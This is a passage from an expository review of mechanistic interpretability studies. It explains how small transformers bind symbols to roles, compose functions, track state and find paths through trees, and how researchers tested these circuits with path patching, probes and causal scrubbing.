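The output head's attention map is the easiest to interpret. For the first three output colours, the head put its largest weight on the correct next colour more than 90 per cent of the time across the test prompts. The head was less reliable for later colours, and two other heads in the same layer partly compensated. Tang and colleagues also checked the OV circuit. When the head attended to a colour, its output pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector that raises that colour's logit, which confirmed that the head copies what it attends to.

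As in the sorting models, the map doesn't show how the head finds the right item, so Tang and colleagues used path patching, working backwards from the output.

They started with the output head's keys. They held its queries at their original values, replaced the signals from all encoder heads except one with their averages, and measured how often the output head still gave its largest weight to the correct colour. They repeated this for each head, and then one stage further back, and identified the primitive-pairing head and the question-broadcast head.

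The same method failed for the queries. A position within the definition depends on where both the argument and the function symbol appear, so no single head can supply it. Tang and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure, removing one encoder head at a time and keeping the others. Removing the primitive-retrieval and function-retrieval heads caused the largest drops.

The choice between these procedures depends on whether the heads duplicate each other, in which case removing one at a time misses them, or each supply only part of the information, in which case keeping one at a time misses them. A researcher who used only one procedure would probably have missed part of this circuit.

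Tang and colleagues then used principal component analysis to reduce the vectors along each route to two dimensions, and labelled each point with the position it should represent. The points for position 1 and position 3 formed separate clusters in the outputs of the question-broadcast and primitive-pairing heads and in the output head's keys. Removing the question-broadcast head together with a near-duplicate destroyed the clusters in the next head along.

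On the query side, Tang and colleagues kept only the two retrieval heads in the encoder and found that the position within the definition still reached the output head. Removing either retrieval head disrupted the clusters in the scanner head's output. These results are good evidence that the heads carry position information and that later heads depend on earlier ones for it.

### Swapping the positions of two arguments

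If the output head matches positions, swapping two positions should make it attend to a predictable wrong colour. Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B in the values of the question-broadcast head, where the key side of the circuit begins, and kept the output head's queries fixed. In the example, red should then have position 3 and blue position 1, so a query for position 3 should make the output head attend to red instead of blue.

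As predicted, the targeted swap consistently moved the output head's attention from one colour to the other. Any large disturbance might reduce attention to the correct colour, but Tang and colleagues found no such systematic shift when they shuffled the position information at random instead.

The effect on the final output was smaller. Accuracy fell from 94 to 76 per cent, and logits fell for the original colours and rose for the swapped ones. If the question has two arguments of different colours, a complete swap would make every output colour wrong. The model therefore still gave the original answer much of the time, even though its main output head was attending to the other colour.

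Tang and colleagues attribute this to the two other heads that copy colours to the output. Those heads would still need the original positions. The swap did not alter the question-broadcast head's near-duplicate in the same layer, so that duplicate may have continued to supply them.

Most steps in the circuit have a similar backup. The primitive-retrieval head has a weaker counterpart and also performs part of the primitive-pairing head's function, while two other decoder heads scan the example much as the main scanner does. When Tang and colleagues removed heads from the whole model one at a time, no single removal reduced performance significantly. A researcher relying on that test alone might have concluded that none of the six heads mattered.

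This is consistent with the finding that removing one retrieval head disrupts the scanner head's output. That experiment measured the effect close to the missing head, while accuracy measures it after other heads may have compensated. Whether a head appears necessary can therefore depend on where researchers measure the effect of removing it.

Besides duplication, a small effect may also occur because other components compensate for the intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers remove a layer of attention heads from a large language model, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that at least some apparent repair comes from components that already oppose each other in the intact model. Removing one of them also weakens the opposition, which can look like a new response to the damage. In Tang and colleagues' model,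 the additional output heads already contribute to the correct colours before any intervention, so duplication may be enough to explain the small effect. Measuring each head's contribution before and after the swap would help check this.

### A rule with no single representation

Earlier research on language models had found function vectors, internal vectors that represent a whole operation, such as giving the opposite of a word. Tang and colleagues looked for something similar by training linear probes to identify the function from the model's vectors at every token position. The probes did no better than chance.

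This result counts against the model selecting one of 60 learned procedures, since a probe could probably detect such a choice. In the proposed circuit, the rule 3, 1, 3 exists only as separate positions attached to the three colours in the example, and the decoder retrieves them one at a time. However, the position of the first output colour already rules out about half of the possible patterns, so a probe at the start token might be expected to do slightly better than chance. A linear probe can also miss information encoded in a more complicated form, so the result is best taken as evidence against a simple vector for the whole rule.

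To check whether the circuit was specific to one model, Tang and colleagues trained another with three encoder layers, three decoder layers and four heads per layer. It reached 96.0 per cent accuracy on a harder task, with up to five arguments per function and outputs of up to 16 colours. They found the same kinds of heads in it, except that a single head performed both primitive pairing and primitive retrieval. They suggest that these roles merged because they are similar and each layer had fewer heads.

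This is useful support for the mechanism, but it doesn't test length generalisation, because the larger model was trained on the longer outputs. The researchers also knew what to look for the second time. Two models trained on closely related tasks can't show how common the circuit is.

Accuracy fell to chance when Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol from second place to first, writing S A B instead of A S B. The arguments and their order were the same, but the function symbol had always been in second place in training.

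The proposed position calculation probably explains this result. In the usual notation, the argument one place after the function symbol is the second argument, but in S A B it is the first. B is now two places after the symbol, a relation that never occurred in the two-argument functions the model trained on. In the question, A has also moved to position 2, which had always held a function in training. The model therefore learned a general way to move colours between positions, but its way of identifying those positions depended on one fixed layout.

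The attention maps from ordinary prompts show colours attending to the function symbol. This weakly suggests that the symbol's position matters, but not that the model would fail completely if the symbol moved. Testing the model with the new notation takes one change to the prompts and gives much clearer evidence.

### How language models bind items to roles

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a related separation between items and their roles in Llama3-70B. Their prompts contained two short sequences with the same pattern, either ABA or ABB, and a third sequence without its last token. The tokens were arbitrary, so the model could not rely on familiar word associations, but it still completed the third sequence correctly 95 per cent of the time.

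Yang and colleagues describe three groups of heads. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the last token of each example to the earlier copy of the same token. The earlier copy is the first token in an ABA sequence and the second in an ABB sequence. The proposed OV circuit passes on the copy's position instead of its identity, which gives the last token a role, A or B. Symbolic induction heads in intermediate layers then predict the role that comes next, and retrieval heads in later layers find the token with that role in the unfinished sequence.

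The early attention pattern could have other explanations, since many heads attend to repeated tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore chose the heads by intervening on them before examining their attention maps. They created pairs of prompts in which the same token ended an example but had a different role in each prompt, and copied a head's output from one prompt to the other. If the prediction shifted towards the other rule, the head must have carried information about the role, because the token had not changed. The selected heads' attention maps largely matched the proposed account.

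Smaller models can solve nearly the same task without the final retrieval step. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. They again found symbol abstraction heads, but in these models the vector at the final position held the two candidate tokens in separate directions, and later layers rotated these directions so that the correct token lined up with the output. Attention maps would not show this step, because the selection happens within the vector.

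Li and Webb tested whether the role controlled the answer by subtracting the average vector for one role and adding the average for the other. They measured how often this changed the model's answer to the one the opposite rule would give. With varied training data, the rate reached 100 per cent. With only 200 training examples, it was near zero, but those models had also failed to generalise.

In training, Li and Webb made some tokens appear only as A and others only as B. When every token was restricted to one role, accuracy on new prompts of the same kind stayed near its ceiling, but the role swap almost never changed the answer. The models could succeed by learning which tokens belonged to which role. When Li and Webb reversed these associations, models with a small vocabulary failed, while models with a larger vocabulary still generalised.

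Tang and colleagues' random symbol assignments would have removed this shortcut. Their model had to infer each symbol's role from the prompt, which may help explain why it learned to route colours by position. The model failed on the function symbol's place, which never varied in the same way.

Roles based on position also become less reliable when there are many items. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examines how nine language models answer questions about pairs of items. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Ann is in the second pair and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves the answer.

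The model's answer shows what kind of pointer the vector contains. If it points to the second pair, the model should answer "jam", because Joe and jam are second in the first prompt. If it points to Ann, the answer should be "ale". If it points directly to the earlier answer, it should be "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three kinds of pointer. With 20 groups of items, position largely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the intended position, which suggests that the model had approximate information about position.

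Tang and colleagues' models handled functions with at most two arguments in the main experiment and five in the larger one, so position information only had to distinguish a few cases. Their results don't show that the same method would work for a function with 20 arguments. The language models seem to handle longer lists by adding other kinds of pointer.

### Why a causal mask can prevent reordering

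Tang and colleagues' encoder has no causal mask, so any token in the prompt can attend to any other. Most language models are decoder-only and have a causal mask. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) prove that the mask prevents one form of reordering, however many layers the model has.

In their task, the model receives a shuffled sequence and an exact description of how it was shuffled, and has to restore the original order. If the rows of a matrix Y are the original items, and P is a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column, then the shuffled sequence and the correct answer are

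Y_P = PY and Y = PᵀY_P

Restoring a shuffled sequence from a description of the shuffle is easier than sorting because the model doesn't have to work out where each item belongs. Suppose red, blue, green is shuffled to green, red, blue. The description of the shuffle takes up places 1 to 3 in the input, and the items take up places 4 to 6. The table shows what happens if the model tries to write the restored sequence in places 4 to 6, the last ones available.

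| Place | Item in the input | Items visible from this place | Item needed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | green | green | red |
| 5 | red | green, red | blue |
| 6 | blue | green, red, blue | green |

Only place 6 can obtain the item it needs. Red has to move from place 5 to place 4, but the mask prevents place 4 from attending to place 5. More layers don't help, because the vector at place 4 never depends on later places. Every permutation that changes the order moves at least one item to an earlier place, so it has the same problem. Putting the items before the description doesn't help either.

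Alur and colleagues prove the result for a simplified transformer with no MLPs, a separate marker for each position, and layers that concatenate their outputs instead of adding them. Concatenation doesn't reduce what the model can compute. The proof depends on the mask, not on these details, and MLPs don't move information between positions, so including MLPs should not remove the obstacle.

The theorem's more important assumption is that the model writes the whole restored sequence, in order, into the residual stream at the input positions. It doesn't cover models that write their answer after the input, as the decoder-only models that sorted coloured shapes and numbers did. Those models could attend to the entire list by the time they produced the first output item, and each new output gave them another position from which to attend to it.

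The result is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. Alur and colleagues are interested in restoring a standard order because it would make a model insensitive to the order of items such as the options in a multiple-choice question. But a model could also achieve this by combining the options at a later token without first putting them in order.

They describe two changes that remove the obstacle. One is to drop the mask, so that two attention layers are enough. In an experiment with ten items, each a row of ten random zeros and ones, the model with a mask had a mean squared error of about 2.5, which is no better than guessing. With the same training settings and random seed but no mask, the error fell to about 0.00015.

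The error with the mask is higher than the theorem alone requires. If the model could write its answer in the positions that hold the shuffled items, about 55 per cent of the items would be visible where it needed them, on average over random permutations. The difference may come from where training required the answer. In the model trained without a mask, the first layer moved the items back to the positions that held the description of the shuffle. If training required the answer there, the masked model could not have seen any of the items.

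The other change keeps the mask and adds blank scratch tokens after the input, one for each item. In the construction, the first layer labels each item with the position where it belongs. In the second layer, the first scratch token attends to the item labelled 1, the second to the item labelled 2, and so on. Tang and colleagues' output head similarly finds a colour by matching a position in its query with a position in the key. The selection becomes exact only as the attention scores grow without limit, but it is very nearly exact with large finite scores.

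The contents of the scratch tokens don't matter, because the tokens only provide extra positions that can attend to the whole input. Alur and colleagues conjecture that these positions could partly explain why language models do better when they write out intermediate steps, apart from any benefit from the steps' contents. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist. Their experiments tested the mask but not the scratch tokens, so they don't show that a model would learn to use the extra positions this way.

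Tang and colleagues' circuit might still work with a causal mask. In the example above, the question comes first, and each of the main encoder heads attends from a later token to an earlier one, which the mask allows. If the question came last, as it often does in prompts to language models, the symbols in the colour list could not attend to it. A decoder-only model would then have to match the arguments with their colours at the question or a later token.

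## Composing functions with every step written out

Tang and colleagues' model had to infer each rule from an example in the prompt. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) instead gave every function its own token, so a model could learn during training what each function does. The hard part was applying several functions in a row, in combinations the model had not seen.

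### A short chain by hand

Each prompt usually has five function tokens followed by six data tokens from a vocabulary of ten. The model has to apply the functions in order. Most experiments used substitutions (the paper calls them bijections), which replace each data token according to a fixed one-to-one table. Some also used permutations, which rearrange the six data tokens. The model writes out the whole sequence after each function in the step-by-step format, but only the final sequence in the direct format.

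A smaller example has two functions and three digits. R reverses the sequence, and S replaces 1 with 5, 4 with 2 and 7 with 0. For the prompt R S 4 1 7, the correct step-by-step output is 7 1 4, then 0 5 2. The table shows what the model needs for each token.

| Output token | Function token | Earlier item | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | R | 7, the third digit in the prompt | copy |
| 1 | R | 1, the second digit in the prompt | copy |
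| 4 | R | 4, the first digit in the prompt | copy |
| 0 | S | 7, the first digit after reversal | 7 → 0 |
| 5 | S | 1, the second digit after reversal | 1 → 5 |
| 2 | S | 4, the third digit after reversal | 4 → 2 |

To output the 0, the model needs only S and the 7 it has already written. In the direct format, it would have to output the 0 immediately after the prompt, using both R and S.

The reversal R and the substitution S require different attention patterns. For any substitution, the relevant item is at the same position in the previous sequence as the output is in the new one. For a permutation, the function determines which position to copy from. A head can carry out a reversal by attending to the right items, but a substitution that changes 7 to 0 requires the model to map the 7 to a 0 as well as attend to it.

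### Familiar and unfamiliar orders

In the main experiment, each of the five places in the chain had its own four substitutions, and the identity function, which leaves the sequence unchanged, could appear at any place. This gives 21 functions and 5⁵ = 3,125 in-order compositions, in which every substitution is in its own place. Allowing any function at any place gives 21⁵ = 4,084,101 compositions, nearly all of them out of order.

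Ramesh and colleagues trained 12-layer models on 100,000 sequences per experiment. They measured accuracy as the share of the final six tokens that were correct, so guessing would give about 10 per cent.

| Format | Training compositions | Test compositions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 21 with at most one active function | in order | does not generalise |
| Step-by-step | the same 21, plus 10 in order | in order | nearly all correct |
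| Step-by-step | 30 to 100 chosen at random, in order | all 3,125 in order | almost perfect |
| Step-by-step | some out of order (about 100) | out of order | partly correct |
| Direct | 2,000 of the 3,125 in order | all 3,125 in order | does not generalise |

Thirty random compositions are almost certain to include every function. Each of the 20 substitutions has a 1 in 5 chance of appearing in a given composition, so the chance that at least one is missing from all 30 is about 2 per cent.

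The 21 compositions with at most one active function also include every substitution, but they weren't enough. One possible reason is that the sequence doesn't change until the active function is applied, so the prompt and every earlier step contain identical copies of each item. The model can succeed without learning which copy to use. In longer chains the copies differ, and only the latest is correct.

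Despite the near-perfect average for in-order compositions, a model trained on 50 random compositions did poorly on chains with few active functions, which were rare in its training data. Only 181 of the 3,125 compositions have two or fewer active functions, so these failures barely affect the average.

Out-of-order compositions were harder. The models generalised to new ones only when the training data included some, and no training set that Ramesh and colleagues tried gave full generalisation. Accuracy fell as more functions were out of their usual places or more of the five functions were active.

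Models can sometimes handle an unfamiliar order, however. When the same four substitutions could appear at every place in training, models again generalised almost perfectly from a small number of compositions. The difficulty seems to arise when each function appears at only one place in the training data.

### Written steps and direct answers

Models trained to give direct answers failed even on chains of two substitutions. With 25 choices for each, there were 625 compositions, and models trained on 500 of them could not solve the other 125. But when one function was a substitution and the other a permutation, training on 250 compositions was enough for models to solve all 625.

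Ramesh and colleagues speculate that this worked because substitutions change the items' values and permutations change their positions. The two functions also give the same result in either order. In the example, substituting first gives 2 5 0, which reverses to 0 5 2 as before. A model could therefore move an item and look up its replacement without first working out an intermediate sequence. It couldn't do this with two substitutions, because the second table has to act on the result of the first.

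Writing out the steps lets the model reuse the same weights for every function. A direct answer requires the model to apply all the functions in a single pass through its layers, so a model that has learned to apply F and then G may have no copy of F in a layer after G. In Ramesh and colleagues' simplified calculation, answering directly multiplies the number of training compositions needed by roughly the chain's length. For a chain of five functions, that raises the number from 100 to about 500, but the direct format still fails with 2,000, so this doesn't fully explain the failure. Ramesh and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist and suggest that training instead finds weights that memorise the compositions.

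A correct direct answer also doesn't show that the model went through the intermediate step. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested language models on questions such as the birth year of a book's author. Some answers involved a detectable representation of the intermediate result (here, the author), while others had no readily detectable trace of it.

### What the one-layer map shows

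Ramesh and colleagues struggled to find a clear pattern in the 12-layer model's attention maps. They suspect that the functions are spread across its layers, and that the heads in each layer pass on items when the prompt includes a function that the layer's MLP can apply. They therefore examined a one-layer model, which also generalised to new in-order compositions of substitutions when it wrote out the steps.

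They kept the five functions fixed and averaged the attention map over 1,000 inputs. Each row had its weight on two tokens: the function to apply next and the item to apply it to. In the example, the row that produces the 0 would have its weight on S and the 7. Unlike in the sorting task, the columns don't need reordering, because the relevant item is at the same position in every prompt.

The attention maps were identical for different choices of functions, so two prompts with different substitution tables could give different outputs from the same map. This is good evidence that the map shows which tokens the model retrieves, but not which operation it applies to them.

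The map also doesn't show how the head finds the function token. During the second step, the head could identify the token by its position in second place, or by whether it is one of the four functions that always come second in training. In models trained only on in-order compositions, functions that shared a place had similar token vectors, so the head could have used either cue. Out-of-order prompts put those four functions in other places, so a head that relied on function identity would attend to the wrong token.

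The result may not extend to permutations, since the map would have to change with the function. A one-layer model would have trouble doing this with a single head, because the head computes its query before it retrieves the function token.

### Where the substitution happens

To locate the computation, Ramesh and colleagues applied the model's own unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each attention layer and each MLP. They call this a linear probe, although it involves no extra training. In the 12-layer model, the accuracy of the resulting predictions rose sharply after the MLPs in the last few layers and rarely rose after attention. In the one-layer model, the whole increase came after the MLP. (One figure caption in the appendix attributes the rise to attention layers, but this is probably a mistake, since the accompanying text attributes it to MLPs.)

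They also worked out weights by hand that would solve a simplified version of the task. The attention layer uses position to find the function token and adds its vector to the item's vector. The two vectors point in separate directions, so the sum preserves both. The MLP then has one hidden unit for each pair of function and item. The unit for S and 7 is active only when both are present, and it replaces them with 0. With 21 functions and ten items, this takes 210 hidden units, while the trained models needed at least 500.

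The probe can miss partial results that are not yet in the form of an output token, and Ramesh and colleagues didn't intervene on the attention layer or the MLP to confirm their roles. But studies of other models that write out their steps suggest similar roles. *Iteration Head* (2024) describes a circuit in which attention fetches the next input and the MLP combines it with the previous result. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), the last three MLPs contributed significantly to updating the state, and one of them accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in the correct state's logit.

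### Retrieving an action at a fixed distance

*Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model* (Forner, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) made the division between retrieval and computation explicit. The model receives a list of actions and a starting state, then writes the state after each action. Each action is a permutation of the possible states, so it turns one state into another, like a substitution in the previous task, rather than rearranging a sequence.

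Suppose there are three states. Action P changes 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, while Q swaps 1 and 2. If the prompt is P Q P 2, the model should write 3, 3, 1. To predict the first 3, it applies the P at position 1 to the 2 at position 4. To predict the second, it applies the Q at position 2 to the 3 at position 5. The action is always three places back because the prompt has three actions, so the head can retrieve it by distance alone, and its attention map is a diagonal whatever the actions are.

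A separate logic module applies the action. It computes the logits for the next state as

z = (Σ oₐMₐ) eₛ

where oₐ is the total attention weight on action a, Mₐ is the module's learned table for that action, and eₛ is a vector that picks out the current state. If the head gives 0.8 to the first P and 0.1 to each of the other two actions, then P has a total weight of 0.9 and Q has 0.1. With perfectly learned tables, state 3 gets a logit of 0.9 and state 1, where Q would lead, gets 0.1. The 0.1 on the other P does no harm, because it is the same action.

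Forner and colleagues trained models with 32 states, 32 actions and ten steps. They tracked three averages: A, the attention weight on the correct action; R, the match between each learned table and the right permutation; and S, its overlap with the wrong ones. Apart from a shared factor and constants, their equations for the rates of change are

- A: A(1 − A)(R − S)
- R: A + (1 − A)/32
- S: (1 − A)/32

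At first, A is about 0.1, as it would be if the head chose among the ten positions at random. The tables for the right actions improve slowly, and the wrong overlaps also grow. Attention can hardly improve until R exceeds S, because retrieving the right action helps little if its table is no better than the others. After that, better attention speeds up the learning of the tables, which in turn improves attention. These equations closely matched the average of 100 simulated models. They also imply that an attention map can look almost uniform even after the logic module has begun to learn.

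Accuracy on the final state rose more suddenly, because errors accumulate over the steps. Forner and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy per step from 90 to 99 per cent raises final accuracy after ten steps from about 36 to 90 per cent. Applying the right permutation to a wrong state always gives another wrong state, so the model can recover only by making a second mistake that happens to cancel the first.

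### Which simplifications the result depends on

Forner and colleagues built much of this division into the model. They gave all tokens the same embedding in the attention head, so the head could use only their positions, and they let it attend only to actions. They fixed the values so that the head passes on the action's identity. The logic module receives the current state directly and has a separate table for each action. They trained the model with teacher forcing. The equations also rely on averages that may not describe other models well.

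The study is therefore better evidence of how retrieval and computation can develop together than of how an ordinary transformer divides its work. Other theoretical studies have a similar limitation. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) assumes that the MLP can already apply a single step, and *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) separates the training of attention and the MLP to simplify the analysis. The one-layer model that Ramesh and colleagues trained is more informative because they didn't impose a division of work between attention and the MLP.

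Retrieval at a fixed distance also limits the model to chains of one length. If the prompt contained 12 actions, a head that has learned to attend ten positions back would retrieve the third action instead of the first. The circuit in *Iteration Head* avoids this by using an earlier head to find the end of the input, which the next head can use to compute the correct position.

Even when a model can find the right action in a longer prompt, the extra length affects its attention more than its MLP. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* points out that the MLP performs the same operation at every step, while the irrelevant statements in a longer chain can make attention more dispersed. The model can tolerate some dispersion if training has concentrated its attention strongly enough.

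## Following a path through a tree across layers

When a model writes out its intermediate results, each step has its own row in the attention map. A model that must look several steps ahead before its next output has to spread those steps across its layers, so they should appear in the same row of each successive layer's map. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues looked for such steps in a model that finds paths through trees in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024).

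### The task and the model

A tree is a network in which every node except the root has exactly one parent. The trees in this experiment have 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges in random order, then gives a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, which is a node without children. The model has to output the nodes on the path from the root to the goal.

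The hard part is choosing between a node's children. If the root has two children, only one leads to the goal, and the model may have to look many edges ahead to find out which. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to learn a similar choice, but in their graphs only the first step required it, and a simple look-up was enough for the rest. Here any node on the path may branch, so the look-up works less often, which may be why training succeeded.

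The model is a decoder-only transformer with six layers, one head per layer, 128-dimensional vectors and about 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 trees and tested it on 15,000 new ones. In free-running generation, it got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of the new trees. By the researchers' formula, about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees are possible, so the model can't have succeeded by memorising them.

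### Climbing from the goal

Suppose a smaller tree has the edges 4→1, 7→2, 9→5, 9→4 and 4→7, with root 9 and goal 2. The correct path is 9, 4, 7, 2. The model would have to choose between 4 and 5 when going down from 9, but going up from 2 involves no choice because every node has only one parent.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model uses backward chaining, starting at the goal and climbing one edge per layer. The table follows the last position in the prompt, where the model has to predict the node after 9.

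| Layer | The last position attends to | Number it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal | 2 |
| 2 | the end of 7→2 | 7 |
| 3 | the end of 4→7 | 4 |
| 4 | the end of 9→4 | 9 |

The climb reaches the root in layer 4, so the next output is 4, the number found just before the root. The climb then starts again from the goal at the new position and needs one fewer layer.

The first layer also combines the two tokens of each edge, one for the parent and one for the child. The first head does this by copying the parent into the child's position. Before this layer, a linear probe could hardly identify the edge from the child's position (an F1 score of 0.11), but afterwards it identified the edge perfectly. At the parent's position, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because the causal mask prevents the parent from attending to the child that follows it.

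In layer 2, the QK circuit can therefore find the edge by its child, 2, while the OV circuit passes on its parent, 7. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this deduction heads. They are like induction heads in reverse, retrieving the token before an earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the one after it. Although the attended column is labelled 2, the last position receives the 7 from it.

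The edges are listed in random order, so the position of the large weights in the list changes from layer to layer. In the example, they fall on the second edge, then the fifth, then the fourth. Stacking the last position's row from each layer in one table, with the edges as columns ordered by distance from the goal, puts the large weights on a diagonal. This is the same rearrangement as in the sorting models, except that the rows are layers instead of outputs.

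### Testing the climb

The main test was causal scrubbing, which replaces a head's output with its output from another prompt that should carry the same information if the proposed account is right. In the example, the layer-3 head should write node 4, which is two edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues would replace its output with one from a different tree in which 4 is also two edges above the goal. If the head does anything that depends on the rest of the tree, the replacement should harm the prediction.

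They measured the share of performance that survived as

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L_model is the model's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacement, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. For paths of up to five edges, the share was close to 100 per cent.

Random guessing among the 35 possible tokens is a low baseline, with a loss of about 3.56. A model that always identified the two children but chose between them at random would have a loss of 0.69 and score about 81 per cent. So a score of 80 per cent would have been weak evidence for the climb, while one close to 100 per cent is strong evidence.

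A single climb can cover at most five edges, because the first layer prepares the edges and only the other five layers can climb. On longer paths, the account still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers did. It failed for the last two layers, where the replacements made the model give wrong answers with high confidence.

### Storing partial paths at commas

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It does this at positions that have no other use, such as the commas between edges, or tokens whose information the model has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens.

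Suppose the path runs from 1 to 8 in numerical order, so it has seven edges. In layers 2 to 4, the last position climbs from 8 to 5. Meanwhile, a comma position that received 5 in layer 1 climbs to 2. In layer 5, the last position can attend to the comma and receive 4, 3 and 2 together. Layer 6 can then supply the remaining edge, from 1 to 2. This idealised case shows how the model can join two short climbs that overlap at one node.

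The layer-5 map would show a large weight on a comma. The comma itself has no bearing on the answer, and another mark would work just as well if the model had learned to use it the same way. To interpret the weight, a reader has to know what earlier layers wrote at that position. Attention rollout would trace the weight back to the edges the comma attended to, but it ignores what each OV circuit passes on.

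The registers come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents them from using it. Each register position tends to start from the same node number whatever the tree. Position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6, but starts from another node if 6 is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the prompt. The model therefore prepares many partial paths, some or all of which may not be needed.

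Brinkmann and colleagues used the attention maps to predict which partial path each register should hold, then trained a linear probe to recover that path from the register's vector. After layer 4, the probe had an F1 score of 92.8 per cent. The maps were useful for predicting the registers' contents here because each head placed nearly all its attention weight on one position.

To test whether the model uses the stored paths, they replaced the registers' vectors after layer 4 with vectors from other trees. They did this at points on the path where the model had to choose between children. As the account predicts, the replacement made no difference when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a significant difference beyond that. But the stored paths did not account for all of the model's performance at these longer distances, so it must have had another way to choose.

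### Looking one step ahead

The other method is a heuristic that favours child nodes that have children of their own. The goal may be many edges away, and a leaf can't lead there. Linear probes could extract almost no information about the current node's children after layer 4, but identified them with an F1 score of 98.2 per cent after layer 6.

To carry out this check, the heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those that start at the current node, which looks like a mistake on an attention map. For each edge they attend to, the OV circuit raises the logit of the parent and lowers the logit of the child. The logits of nodes already on the path are also lowered.

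In the small tree, with the model at 9, the heads would attend to the three edges other than 9→4 and 9→5. Suppose each of these edges raises its parent's logit by 1 and lowers its child's by 1. Node 4 gains 2 because it is the parent in two of them, and it loses nothing because the heads don't attend to the edge that leads to it. Node 7 gains 1 as a parent and loses 1 as a child. Nodes 1 and 2 each lose 1, and 5 stays at 0, so 4, the correct child, has the highest logit.

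Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing but left intact what the last two heads received from the edges and the registers. This recovered most of the performance on paths of all lengths, which confirms that the rest of their account holds for long paths. The test is less demanding than the first because it exempts those signals from replacement, so it can't show that they work in the way the researchers propose.

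The heuristic also affects how much the 99.7 per cent accuracy shows. In a tree of 16 nodes, a path of 13 edges uses 14 nodes and leaves only two for side branches. Most nodes on such a path have a single child, and a side branch is often just a leaf, so looking one step ahead is usually enough. The test trees came from the same distribution as the training trees. The model would probably do much worse on larger trees whose long paths have long side branches, because neither the climb nor the heuristic would reliably identify the correct next node.

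### The same facts in another order

The model trained on edges in random order, but Brinkmann and colleagues analysed it only on prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. They say that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms, with different positions as registers. The order may matter more than they suggest, because a position can only combine facts that come before it.

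Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, examined the effect of order in chains without branches. The prompt gives facts such as 2→3 and 1→2, followed by a starting number, and the model has to output the number that comes a fixed number of steps later in the chain. None of the test facts appeared in training.

They worked out how far a model could get under simplified rules. In the first layer, a position combines the two halves of a fact. In later layers, it takes in everything held by any earlier position with which it shares a number. Many positions do this at once, so the partial chains grow quickly. For a model with L layers, the largest number of steps lies between

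2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2

and the order of the facts determines where in this range it falls. Three layers allow three or four steps, and six allow between 31 and 121. The six-layer tree model, which climbs five edges from the goal, comes nowhere near the limit.

The chain 1→2→3→4→5 shows why order in the prompt matters for three layers. By the end of layer 2, the last position holds 1 and 2. To reach 5 in layer 3, it needs another position that holds everything from 2 to 5. Only the position of 3→4 can gather all this in one layer, because it shares a number with both 2→3 and 4→5. The causal mask allows this only if 3→4 comes after both in the prompt.

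Tian and colleagues trained three-layer models, with one head per layer, to test this prediction. The models solved three-step problems almost perfectly. On four-step problems, accuracy was about 90 per cent when the third fact came after the second and fourth, and about 20 per cent otherwise. If the facts are randomly ordered, the third comes after the other two a third of the time, so average accuracy would be about 43 per cent. Tian and colleagues report 46.1 per cent in the main text and 35 to 40 per cent in the appendix.

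The models solved 25.1 per cent of five-step problems, although under the rules three layers can never gather enough information to do so. Choosing at random from the 13 numbers in a chain of 12 facts would be right about 8 per cent of the time, so the models evidently had partial information that let them rule out some answers.

### Masking one link at a time

Tian and colleagues also looked for the attention links that the model needs. They took a prompt that the model answered correctly and masked a single link, the attention from one position to another in one layer. They marked the link as important if the answer became wrong, then restored it and tested the next. They tested the residual connections in the same way. With 25 tokens, each head has 325 possible links, so a three-layer model with one head per layer has 975.

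The important links need not have the largest weights. In one example, the facts included 59→67, 67→74 and 74→42. The important links formed the route that the rules predict when 67→74 came last of these three, but became disordered when the researchers moved it earlier.

The comparison supports the proposed account, but it covers only one pair of prompts. The method can miss a route that has a backup, as removing single heads did in Tang and colleagues' circuit. It also depends on the model answering correctly to begin with. With an unfavourable order, the model often has to guess from partial information, and a small disturbance could change the guess, so some of the disorder may reflect how fragile the answer was.

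To find out which registers mattered in a particular tree, Brinkmann and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to them in both of the last two layers. If they had blocked it in only one, the last position could still have picked up the same partial path through the other.

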